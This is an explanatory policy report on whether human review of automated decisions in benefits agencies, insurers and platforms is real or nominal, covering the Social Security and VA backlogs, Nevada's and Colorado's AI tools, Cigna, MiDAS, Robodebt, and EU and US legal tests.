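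The law sets no clear minimum for human review. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise complaint decisions, but someone who approves a software-proposed answer every ten seconds could arguably meet that requirement while providing only nominal review. The Act also does not specify how many staff a platform needs, and Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, confirmed that it has no specific rules on resources for content moderation. The Act does require outside audits, and the accounting firm KPMG found that Article 20 was among the duties that drew the most negative opinions from auditors in 2024/2025.

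A platform could show that people really supervise its moderation by publishing how many appeals a person read and how long they spent on each. It could also have a second reviewer decide a random sample of the rejected appeals again without knowing the first outcome, and publish how often the two decisions differed.

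## What do backlogs in benefits agencies show?

Benefits agencies mostly decide a claim before they pay anything, unlike platforms, which usually remove a post first and consider the user's complaint afterwards. When an agency has too few people to decide claims, claimants therefore wait without payment.

The queue for Social Security disability benefits in the United States is one of the largest. Officials decide the claims themselves, so the backlog shows how people cope with volume even without an AI system to supervise.

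### From application to hearing

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays disability benefits to people who are too ill or disabled to work. An examiner in a state office collects the medical records and makes the first decision. If the examiner denies the claim, the claimant has 60 days to ask for reconsideration, a review of the file by a different examiner. If the second examiner also denies it, the claimant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who can question the claimant and expert witnesses and take new evidence. The claimant can then appeal to the agency's Appeals Council and, after that, to the federal courts.

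Each stage has its own queue. *SSA's Challenges to Serving SSA Beneficiaries*, from AFGE Council 220, the union for the agency's field staff, uses the agency's budget figures to compare fiscal years 2017 and 2026. The average time for a first decision rose from 111 days to 220, and for reconsideration from 101 days to 248. A hearing takes another 8.4 months on average, according to Chronicle Legal, which publishes statistics drawn from the agency's data. Someone who needs all three stages therefore waits about two years.

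National Taxpayers Union's *Seven Questions for Social Security Administration Commissioner Bisignano* points out that reconsideration is optional at other agencies with similar hearings, though people who skip it can't add new records later. Making reconsideration optional for disability claims would spare some people months of waiting for a second refusal. But judges, whose queue is already growing, would also get some cases that an examiner could have settled.

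### Why agencies make people wait

Much of the delay comes from due process, the constitutional guarantee that the government will follow fair procedures. An agency has to gather evidence, apply the law and give reasons, and a claimant who disagrees can appeal to a judge. In unemployment insurance, the former employer can dispute the claim, and the adjudicator, the official who decides it, may then have to question both sides and wait for their answers. This can take weeks, according to Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*.

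An agency could act first and correct its mistakes later, as platforms do. If it paid everyone at once, some of the money would go to people who did not qualify, and they might have spent it by the time the agency asked for it back. Refusing everyone at once would mean that people who did qualify had to appeal to get anything. Waiting leaves new claimants with no benefit to live on in the meantime, though it looks more neutral than either. In interviews published by the disability rights organisation DREDF, people who help claimants described clients who became sicker, lost their homes or died while waiting.

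Fairness requires agencies to decide within a reasonable time, so due process pushes them to hurry as well as to be thorough. During the pandemic, the share of American unemployment benefits paid on time fell from 90% to 52%. Magesh and colleagues argue that heavy caseloads make decisions slower, less accurate and less consistent.

One way to ease this conflict is to speed up only decisions that favour claimants. The Social Security Administration's *Celebrating 70 Years of Disability* (2026) describes a rule that lets experienced examiners fully approve certain claims on their own authority. They have made more than 150,000 faster decisions this way since 2025. It makes sense to reserve the slower checks for refusals, because a mistaken refusal usually does more harm than a mistaken approval.

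### A backlog that moved

Over the past two years the queue for first decisions has shrunk while the queue for hearings has grown.

| Date | Initial claims pending | Hearings pending |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 1.27 million | – |
| January 2025 | – | 271,000 |
| February 2026 | 830,000 | 344,000 |
| September 2026 | 911,000 | 349,000 (projected) |

The first two figures for initial claims come from the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). The latest comes from *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), which correctly presents it as a 23% fall since fiscal 2024, though the backlog has grown by about 10% since February. The counts of pending hearings come from Romig and O'Connor's *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting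 Damage* (2026). The projection comes from the agency's budget request, as reported in Allsup's *As SSA Projects 24% Increase In Pending Disability Hearings* (2026). Allsup represents claimants and has an interest in persuading them that they need help.

Clearing one queue can easily lengthen the next. Suppose examiners clear an extra 300,000 claims and refuse 60% of them. Romig and O'Connor report that more than a third of people refused at the first stage appeal. If one third do so here, the extra decisions lead to 60,000 appeals, and those that reconsideration does not settle reach the judges several months later. These people would probably have appealed eventually, but now their appeals arrive together.

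The judges were also deciding fewer cases. Chronicle Legal counts 354,582 hearing decisions in fiscal 2024 and 328,805 in fiscal 2025, about 26,000 fewer. Pending hearings rose by 73,000 between January 2025 and February 2026. The periods don't match exactly, but the drop in decisions could explain roughly a third of the increase, and most of the rest probably came from new appeals.

The two queues combined shrank between 2024 and early 2026 because pending initial claims fell by far more than pending hearings rose. But a single total doesn't show that a case waiting for a hearing takes more work to decide than an initial claim, or that the person waiting has usually been denied twice already.

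### Two accounts of the same figures

The Social Security Administration (2025) reported that the average time for a first decision on a disability claim fell from 240 days in January 2025 to 209 that November. The agency credits better technology and higher productivity. It decided 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal 2025, 10% more than the year before, and says examiners have since raised their weekly output by another 13%. According to GovCIO's *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization*, the agency has also processed more than 340,000 Medicare claims automatically from application to decision.

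Romig and O'Connor of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposed the cuts, calculate that the agency lost about 7,500 employees in the year to January 2026, including 13% of its judges. It also lost hundreds of attorneys and paralegals, many of whom helped judges prepare for hearings and write decisions. In September 2025 the agency stopped publishing detailed monthly figures on hearings. Romig and O'Connor also cite an analysis by Jack Smalligan of the Urban Institute, who suggested that fewer new claims and a higher refusal rate could explain the smaller backlog.

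Both accounts may be partly right. Deciding 10% more claims helped many people get an answer sooner. But a refusal removes a claim from the first queue just as an approval does, so the size of that queue doesn't show whether the decisions were right. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administrative issues at the Social Security Administration* (2026) warns that a drop in quality would be harder to see than a drop in service.

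Judges' decisions on appeals offer a partial test of whether examiners have started refusing many more valid claims. If examiners had, judges would probably be granting a larger share of appeals, but that share has not risen so far. Judges granted 58.4% of the cases they decided in fiscal 2024, 58.3% in fiscal 2025 and 57.6% in the year to July 2026. However, at the average times for reconsideration and hearings, a claim refused in February 2026 would not get a judge's decision until the middle of 2027, so it is too early to rule out an increase in wrongful refusals this way.

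(The 57.6% is a reversal rate, so it needs the same caution as the platforms' figures. A judge may also have newer medical evidence than the examiner had.)

The agency also says that hearing waits are at a record low, although more people are waiting. This is possible because the average covers only people who have already had their hearing. In the year to July 2026, judges made 355,317 decisions. At that pace, the 344,000 pending hearings would take more than 11 months to decide, though the queue would clear somewhat sooner because judges dismiss some cases without deciding them. Unless judges speed up further, people joining the queue now can expect to wait longer than those who have just left it. Chronicle Legal's average wait had already risen from 8 months in fiscal 2025 to 8.4 months. The agency reports a fall of 72 days since fiscal 2024, so the two probably measure the wait differently.

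The judges have already sped up a good deal. Chronicle Legal's count of active judges fell from 1,106 in fiscal 2025 to 1,000 in the year to July 2026, while the average number of decisions per judge rose from 297 to 355. The site lists 1,194 active judges elsewhere, so the exact number is doubtful, but the 20% rise in decisions per judge fits the agency's statement that judges are completing nearly 20% more cases a day. For a judge who works 1,760 hours a year, that rise would cut the time available per decision from 5.9 hours to 5.0. Video hearings and better software may have saved that hour without any loss of care, but the judges may also be reading less of each file, and counts of completed cases don't show which is happening.

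### How often do officials get it wrong?

Human officials make many mistakes, but critics often compare automated decisions with an ideal official who has read everything. Magesh and colleagues cite error rates of 20–40% in the federal workers' compensation system and report that 44% of food stamp denials are incorrect. The workers' compensation figure comes from a government audit that is at least 18 years old. The food stamp figure comes from data on "case and procedural" errors, which can include a faulty notice to someone who did not qualify anyway. Even half of either rate would be high for decisions about whether people can afford to eat.

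Officials also disagree with each other. Chronicle Legal gives the approval rates of 1,000 Social Security judges for the year to July 2026:

| Share of decisions granting benefits | Judges |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 281 |
| 50–70% | 511 |
| Above 70% | 208 |

One judge granted 98.2% of 273 cases, and 489 of the 1,000 judges had grant rates outside the 50–70% range. Some variation is inevitable, because a judge may happen to get an unusually strong set of claims. But if each judge had decided about 355 similar cases by the same standard, chance would have put only about two judges outside that range.

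Differences between places explain some of the spread in judges' approval rates, since claimants in one city may be older or sicker than in another. Comparing judges in the same office would be fairer, because they draw on the same pool of cases. Approval rates also can't show which judges are right. But the spread is so wide that the outcome of some claims almost certainly depends on who hears them, which researchers have called "benefits roulette".

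Disagreement among officials makes AI systems harder to evaluate as well as easier to defend. Agencies often measure a system's accuracy by asking officials whether they agree with its decisions. If two officials would decide the same case differently, the system can fail the test because of which official reviewed it, or pass because it made the same mistake as the reviewer.

### Nevada's five-minute drafts

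Nevada plans to use AI at a later stage, after the hearing. A state employee called a referee hears appeals about unemployment benefits, takes evidence from both sides and must issue a written decision within 30 days. Under the new process, a Google system reads the hearing material, checks the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must approve. The state has budgeted $2.6 million for the system, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

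Officials expect a draft to take five minutes. The agency says that review can add between 10 and 30 minutes, while writing a decision without AI takes anything from 10 minutes to several hours. The savings therefore depend on the case:

| Time without AI | Time with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15–35 minutes | 5–25 minutes slower |
| 30 minutes | 15–35 minutes | Between 15 minutes faster and 5 minutes slower |
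| 2 hours | 15–35 minutes | 85–105 minutes faster |
| 4 hours | 15–35 minutes | 205–225 minutes faster |

If referees can do something else while the system writes, the times with AI fall by five minutes, but AI still saves no time on a ten-minute case. Nearly all the savings come from long cases, which a person would have the most trouble reviewing in half an hour. A referee who approves a four-hour case after ten minutes saves three hours and 45 minutes, while one who spends two hours rechecking the evidence saves less than two hours. Referees therefore have the most temptation to rush the most complicated cases, where the draft is probably most likely to be wrong. State senator Skip Daly worries about habit: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

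Unlike many reviewers, Nevada's referees have heard the witnesses themselves, so they can compare a draft with what they remember. This should help them spot omissions, which physicians checking AI-written messages found as hard to notice as false statements. It would have been useful in testing, when the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not take information from all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said both problems had been fixed.

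The contract requires the system to produce decisions that state workers judge correct in 90% of cases, and the state wants the true figure to be a bit higher. At 90%, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong, and referees would probably miss some of them. Whether the result would be an improvement depends on how often referees err when they write decisions themselves. Nevada could compare the two by having experts assess both kinds of decision without knowing which ones the system drafted.

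Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation had not yet launched the tool when The Nevada Independent wrote about it in 2026, and was still testing it on old appeals. Yet *Transforming Public Service*, the department's entry for a 2025 technology award, reports that the tool cut decision time by up to 75%. That figure can at most describe tests, and "up to" makes it the best case rather than the average. By the time of the 2026 article, the pandemic backlog that prompted the project had subsided without the tool.

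### Colorado's randomised trial

Colorado tested its tool much more carefully. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford worked with the state's labour department and the US Department of Labor on software that helps adjudicators question people about unemployment claims. For example, a worker may say they quit because the workplace was unsafe, while the employer says they simply left. The adjudicator then needs to find out what the worker complained about and how the employer responded.

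The tool uses two language models. One reads the claim and suggests topics. The adjudicator chooses among these topics or adds instructions, and the other model then drafts questions that the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. Claims data could not leave the agency's systems, so the researchers used small versions of Meta's Llama 3, which they trained on questions from experienced adjudicators. These models are far weaker than the best available in 2026, so a newer model might do better.

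Eight adjudicators took part. The researchers chose 200 old claims from workers who had quit and gave each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator handled ten claims a week, using the tool every other week, and chance decided whether they started with it. Because the adjudicators' work varied so much from person to person, the researchers compared each adjudicator's work with the tool to their own work without it. Nobody received a claim they had handled before. One adjudicator left the trial after a promotion, so the researchers collected 788 sets of questions instead of 800.

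Six members of the agency's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. They scored their preference on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. They made 1,598 comparisons among four kinds of draft: those written by adjudicators with the tool, those written by adjudicators without it, those written by the tool alone, and the questions the agency had originally sent.

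The tool saved almost no time. Adjudicators who used it finished only four seconds sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They asked slightly more questions (4.3 on average instead of 3.8), but were no more likely to ask any, since they followed up on 87% of claims either way. The comparisons of quality were less straightforward:

| Drafts compared | Which did reviewers prefer? | Comparisons | p-value |
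|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicators with the tool and without it | No clear preference | 750 | 0.37 |
| Tool alone and original questions | Tool 54%, original 31%, equal 14% | 90 | 0.1 |
| Adjudicators without the tool and original questions | Adjudicators 56%, original 26% | 105 | 0.001 |
| Adjudicators with the tool and tool alone | Adjudicators with the tool, strongly | 202 | Below 0.001 |

(The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one.)

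User satisfaction would have been a poor reason to buy the tool. All eight adjudicators found it useful and six said they would use it regularly, but only half thought it saved them time.

Colorado's time savings should also worry Nevada, because they came mainly on easy claims that would have taken only a few minutes anyway. On complicated claims, where Nevada expects to save the most time, Colorado's adjudicators spent the time they had saved on editing the draft. A ruling is a different document from a list of questions, and Nevada's referees may edit less. But if they have to correct as much as Colorado's adjudicators did, the four-hour cases will not shrink to 35 minutes.

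### Why the comparisons disagree

The tool appeared to beat the old records but did not help the people who used it. Adjudicators working without AI also beat the old records, by a slightly larger margin than the tool did (third row of the table), which explains most of this discrepancy. Comparing the tool only with past work would have made it seem responsible for an improvement that people could make on their own.

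Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why unaided adjudicators did so well. The agency chose the participants, who may have been better than the average adjudicator who wrote the old records. The trial gave them good conditions, with no backlog and all the relevant information in one place. The participants also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. The trial can't separate these explanations, which call for different responses. If the conditions made the difference, the agency might get better questions by redesigning its software or hiring more staff.

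The trial removed the backlog, so it could not test whether the tool would help during one, when agencies most want it. The researchers think it probably would, especially when a surge of claims forces an agency to rely on inexperienced staff. This is reasonable, since the tool's drafts do not get worse as the queue grows. But even the tool's advantage over the old records comes from only 90 comparisons and is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < 0.05).

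The tool may also make the quality of adjudicators' drafts more consistent. Two adjudicators said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the other adjudicators' drafts to theirs without the tool, but that gap disappeared with it. If this held up, it would be a gain in a system where outcomes depend on who handles the claim. But the finding comes from two people, whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers and not by random assignment.

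Magesh and colleagues found no sign of automation bias. Adjudicators used the tool's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and reviewers preferred the edited versions. This is encouraging, but adjudicators can edit a draft heavily and still miss its worst mistake, and the researchers planted no errors to see how often adjudicators would catch them. The study also measured the quality of the questions but not whether claimants got the right decision. Better questions should lead to better decisions, but only a longer trial that followed claims through to any appeal could confirm this.

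### Faster decisions for veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reports the largest improvement. Its average time to decide a disability claim fell from 141.5 days in January 2025 to 78.6 in May 2026, with accuracy above 94%, according to Traders Union's *U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs tops 2 million disability claims processed*. Its backlog fell by 72% to under 75,000 claims, and the VA decided a record of more than three million claims in fiscal 2025, according to MyChesCo's *VA Cuts Claims Backlog as Disability Decisions Accelerate* (2026).

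The VA and Social Security backlogs are not comparable, because the VA counts a claim as part of its backlog only after 125 days. At three million claims a year and 78.6 days each, about 650,000 claims would be in progress at any time. The backlog figure excludes most of them because they have not been pending that long.

The accuracy figure also depends on what the department counts. If it decides 94% of claims correctly, three million decisions a year include about 180,000 with an error. Veterans often claim for several conditions at once, though. If the department decides 94% of conditions correctly, and mistakes are independent, a claim for five conditions is entirely right only 73% of the time (0.94⁵).

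The VA uses automated decision support software to gather the evidence relevant to a claim from a veteran's records and summarise it for the employee who decides. This probably saves time, because searching medical records is slow. But the summary can leave out a document that would have changed the decision, and an employee who relies on the summary has no reason to look for that document.

The overall figures reflect staffing, overtime, changes in procedure and the mix of claims as well as the software. They are also before-and-after comparisons, which would have misled Colorado. To measure the software's effect, the VA could randomly assign similar claims to employees with and without it, then have experts check both sets against the full records without knowing which claims were handled with the software.

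## When does a person's approval not count as review?

An approval does not count as review if the person giving it could not have found a mistake or could not have corrected one. The clearest examples come from insurance and welfare, and most involve fairly simple software.

### Three failures

Cigna, an American health insurer, uses a system called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with the procedure the patient's doctor billed for. If the pair isn't on Cigna's list of accepted combinations, the software marks the claim for refusal and a company doctor signs off the refusal. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal documents and interviews with former staff, that Cigna's doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

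Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours over two months signing refusals through its PxDx system. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 85 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna replied that PxDx deals mainly with cheap, routine tests that patients have already had, and that it gets doctors paid faster. The defence has some force, because a doctor can exercise judgment once, when drawing up the list that PxDx applies, rather than for every claim. But then the signature on each claim adds nothing, and it would be more honest to tell patients that software refused the claim under a general rule.

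In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency switched on MiDAS, software that searched claims for signs of fraud. When a claimant's account of their earnings differed from the employer's, MiDAS sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer used. Claimants who did not answer within ten days could face a finding of fraud, a demand for the money and a penalty of four times the amount. Some of the discrepancies were false because the software spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt averaged annual income. Robert Charette's 2018 account in *IEEE Spectrum* gives the results of the agency's own later check of the findings up to August 2015:

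| Who decided | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these make about 44,000 false accusations. The table shows that decisions with "some human involvement" can still be wrong nearly half the time. It does not prove that staff halved the error rate, because they may have handled different kinds of case. Lawsuits, state auditors and the agency's re-examination of its files revealed the scale of the failure, and in 2022 Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement.

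Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, removed most of the people who used to check cases. Before it, compliance officers investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year between tax and welfare records, and they could ask employers for payslips. At its peak, the scheme started about that many cases in a week. Recipients had to find years-old payslips themselves, and if they could not, the department calculated a debt from their average income. An official who looked at such a debt often had no record of what the person had earned in the fortnights it covered.

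Tribunal members began to set aside individual debts in 2017. The department neither appealed nor changed its method, and because the tribunal did not publish these rulings, each helped only one person. Deanna Amato's case in the Federal Court stopped the scheme. Her supposed debt of A$2,754 fell to A$1.48 once officials obtained her actual wages, and in November 2019 the government conceded that it had raised the debt unlawfully. It had used the same method to claim about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had received internal legal advice against the method as early as 2014.

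People could appeal in all three cases, and some won. But it took journalists, auditors or courts to show that the individual mistakes had a common cause.

### Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that cover more than half of the Americans enrolled in Medicare, the public health programme for older and disabled people. Patients often need the plan's approval, called prior authorisation, before a treatment. Federal rules require a physician or another suitable professional to review any refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it, so formally these refusals have already had human review.

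KFF, a health policy research organisation, publishes figures on what happens next. In 2024:

- the plans decided about 53 million requests and refused 4.1 million of them (7.7%), wholly or in part
- patients or their doctors appealed about 11.5% of the refusals, or roughly 470,000
- the plans overturned about 81% of the refusals that people appealed, or roughly 380,000.

Appeals changed only about 9% of all refusals, and 3.6 million refusals were never appealed. A doctor may send extra records with an appeal, so the 81% of appealed refusals that changed probably include some that were reasonable based on the original file.

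An audit sample gives a better idea of the error rate. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued during one week of June 2019, and found that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. At that rate, the 4.1 million refusals in 2024 would include about 530,000 wrong ones. Even if every successful appeal had corrected one of these, about 150,000 would have stood. The real number is probably higher, since some appeals must have succeeded because of new records.

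The number of refusals is a poor excuse for not properly reviewing each one. Spending five minutes on each of the 4.1 million refusals would take about 340,000 hours a year, or fewer than 200 full-time reviewers for the whole country. Spending 20 minutes on each would take fewer than 800.

### Signs of nominal review

The time spent on each case is the easiest sign to check. Even a conscientious doctor could not read a medical file in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors took. Longer times are harder to interpret. An average of five minutes can mean that every case got five minutes, or that nine in ten got ten seconds and the rest got 48 minutes. The second pattern might be sensible if the reviewer picked the right cases to spend longer on, but an organisation can only detect it by looking at the whole spread of times.

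Missing evidence is another sign that an approval was not a review. More time will not help a reviewer who sees only the system's conclusion, or a file without the document that would contradict it. An organisation can record which documents reviewers opened before approving a decision and check whether the file contained the information they needed. Robodebt's files often lacked this information.

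Penalties for disagreeing are harder to see from outside. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long Medicare Advantage patients would need to stay in a nursing home. Managers wanted stays kept within 1% of the prediction, or about five hours for an average stay of 20 days, and employees who strayed further risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said that the algorithm only guided care planning and did not decide coverage, but that distinction makes little practical difference when employees have to follow the prediction so closely.

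McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that organisations commonly penalise the person they appointed to override the system. The article also mentions contractors who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI and lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading. Reviewers who do this can produce plausible working times and comments, so neither would reveal that they had used AI.

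The fourth sign, a near-total absence of overrides, is the one that people most often cite. Like the 5% override rate for VioGén, it means little unless someone knows how often the system is wrong. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors, never overturns a correct decision, and approves 1,000 cases in a row:

| Machine's error rate | Overrides to expect in 1,000 cases | Chance of no overrides at all |
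|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 0.5% | 3 | 5% |
| 1% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30 | Practically nil |

A reviewer who catches 60% of a machine's errors could easily approve 1,000 decisions in a row if the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases. If the machine is wrong once in 100, such a reviewer would almost certainly have changed at least one decision, so 1,000 straight approvals suggest that the actual catch rate is far below 60%.

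A higher override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful either. Suppose a machine gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and a bored reviewer reverses 5% of all the decisions at random. The override rate matches the error rate, which looks ideal, but the reviewer corrects about 25 errors and adds about 475, raising the number of wrong decisions from 500 to about 950. An organisation that sets its reviewers a quota of overrides could easily get this result.

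### The European tests

Courts usually have to decide whether a person took part in a decision before they can assess how well that person reviewed it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect someone's legal position or affect them about as seriously. Exceptions include cases where the person affected consents or the decision is necessary for a contract. In those two cases, the organisation must still let them obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

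The article applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but an organisation cannot escape it by adding an employee who approves everything. European data protection authorities said in guidelines revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot fabricate human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. An appeal court in Amsterdam took a similar view in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what these employees knew or were qualified to judge.

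In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. Under that reading, the woman could have been left without protection, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have been responsible for the refusal.

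A low override rate is much better evidence of whether a score determines the outcome than of how well people review it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. This suggests that the score effectively determined who got a loan, whether or not it was accurate. A bank that follows an accurate score in 99% of cases may therefore make good lending decisions while still relying on automated ones.

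The EU's AI Act regulates the system and its users in advance. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies someone at a distance by their face or other features, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

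These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments passed that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. McClune complains that nobody has told companies how to comply or who the overseer should be. This is a little unfair, since the Act describes what overseers must be able to do. But it sets no minimum time per case and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An organisation could therefore train its reviewers, give them an override button, and still send them more cases than they can read.

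### The American due-process balance

In the United States, due process binds governments but not private companies, so it covers Michigan's agency and not Cigna. The leading case is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge lost his Social Security disability benefits after officials considered a questionnaire and reports from his doctors, and he argued that they should have given him a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

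1. how much the person stands to lose
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The court decided that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough. The parties had offered it reversal rates ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of the decisions that people took to a hearing. The court declined to base its ruling on either figure.

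The second factor is close to the catch rate. If an agency stops 10,000 people's benefits and 5% of these decisions are wrong, a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors keeps 200 people from wrongly losing income. A nominal reviewer protects no one, so the safeguard has no value however little it costs. In court, an agency might argue that it need not provide reviewers who catch almost nothing. A claimant might answer that the agency therefore has no real safeguard against its errors and must provide another, such as a hearing before the payments stop.

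Michigan's procedure does poorly on all three factors. Claimants stood to lose benefits, wages and tax refunds, most of the automated findings were wrong, and a phone call would have cost little. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that claimants had a clearly established right to notice and a chance to be heard before such a loss, and let a lawsuit against agency officials proceed. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for due process violations. The agency had abandoned fully automated fraud findings in 2015.

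### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has gone further than most in describing what evidence of review should look like. In May 2026 it replaced an earlier AI law with one on automated decision-making technology, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The new law covers systems that "materially influence" decisions about access to jobs, housing, credit, health care, insurance and public benefits, among other things. It does not cover content moderation, under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The Attorney General adopted detailed rules on November 19, 2026, which are due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

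Under the law, a system's output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. An outsider can rarely prove either, so the rules shift the burden of proof to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text, under which the state presumes that the output influenced the decision if the system scores, ranks, classifies or recommends a person and the deployer looks at the result before or during the decision.

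The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence about whoever made the decision. It can show that this person:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the system's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had enough expertise in the subject.

A decision that contradicts the output also counts as evidence. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney cites, warns employers that merely saying a human made the final decision is not a rebuttal.

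In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the interviews and the reading. If the manager simply hires the top-ranked candidate, the employer has no evidence to rebut the presumption.

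The wording changed after August, when the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked for comments on two versions. Under one, a factor was trivial only if its effect on the outcome was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and an employer could point to a judgment that the manager had recorded before seeing the score. Under the other, a score could count as trivial if other factors played a significantly larger role. The adopted rules' list of evidence, which includes independent analysis, authority and expertise, resembles the second version. It also includes time, which neither August list mentioned. That addition was a clear improvement, because even a manager with full authority and 20 years' experience cannot assess 300 applications in an hour.

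If an employer fails to rebut the presumption, the law applies to its system, but the failure is not itself a violation. The employer must then tell rejected candidates within 30 days what part the system played. Under the draft rules in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the notice must also describe the role of any human reviewer and give specific reasons. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but "internal standards" would not.

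Rejected candidates can also ask for a person to review the decision. According to Staney, the employer has to confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without help from AI. The August draft, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins summarised it, called for an independent reviewer who had the power to override the decision, training on the system, and more expertise where the consequences were more serious. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the original decision-maker or one of their subordinates. The draft also included a test of whether a review is commercially reasonable. The workload seems manageable if few people ask. If an employer rejects 10,000 applicants and 5% of them request a review that takes half an hour, the reviews take 250 hours. The other 9,500 decisions are not reconsidered, as with insurance refusals that nobody appeals.

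California's rules, which also take effect on January 1, 2027, cover a system only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Human involvement means that a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The employer whose hiring manager interviews everyone would probably not be covered in California, whereas in Colorado it is covered by default and has to prove that it should be exempt. For systems that are covered, California goes further than Colorado in one respect by generally requiring a business to offer people either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human reviewer.

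### Where Colorado's test could fail

Under the Colorado rules, an employer that can prove real review is exempt from the other duties. This gives employers a reason to review decisions properly, but also to produce records that merely look like proof. A manager can tick "I independently reviewed the file" in a second. Logs of opened documents and time spent are harder to fake, but the rules don't define "reasonably necessary" time, so regulators or courts will have to decide how much is enough for a job application or a loan. Accepting a disagreement with the system as evidence of review is reasonable in a single case, but doing so across a company could encourage random overrides that make decisions worse.

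A larger gap is that the law itself excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. If a summary leaves out a key document, as the VA's could, an official may refuse a valid claim without seeing a score or a recommendation. The summary would then have influenced the decision more than many scores would. The exclusion sensibly keeps ordinary office software out of the law, but it also exempts AI tools that can introduce errors the reviewer can't see.

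Businesses object that the rules are too strict. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, for a narrower presumption, at least 12 months to comply after the final rules are published, and a published estimate of the costs. The Attorney General's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw points out that this offer does not bind it later. The request for a cost estimate is fair, because proper review takes staff time, and writing rules without accounting for that time encourages organisations to spend fewer minutes on each case.

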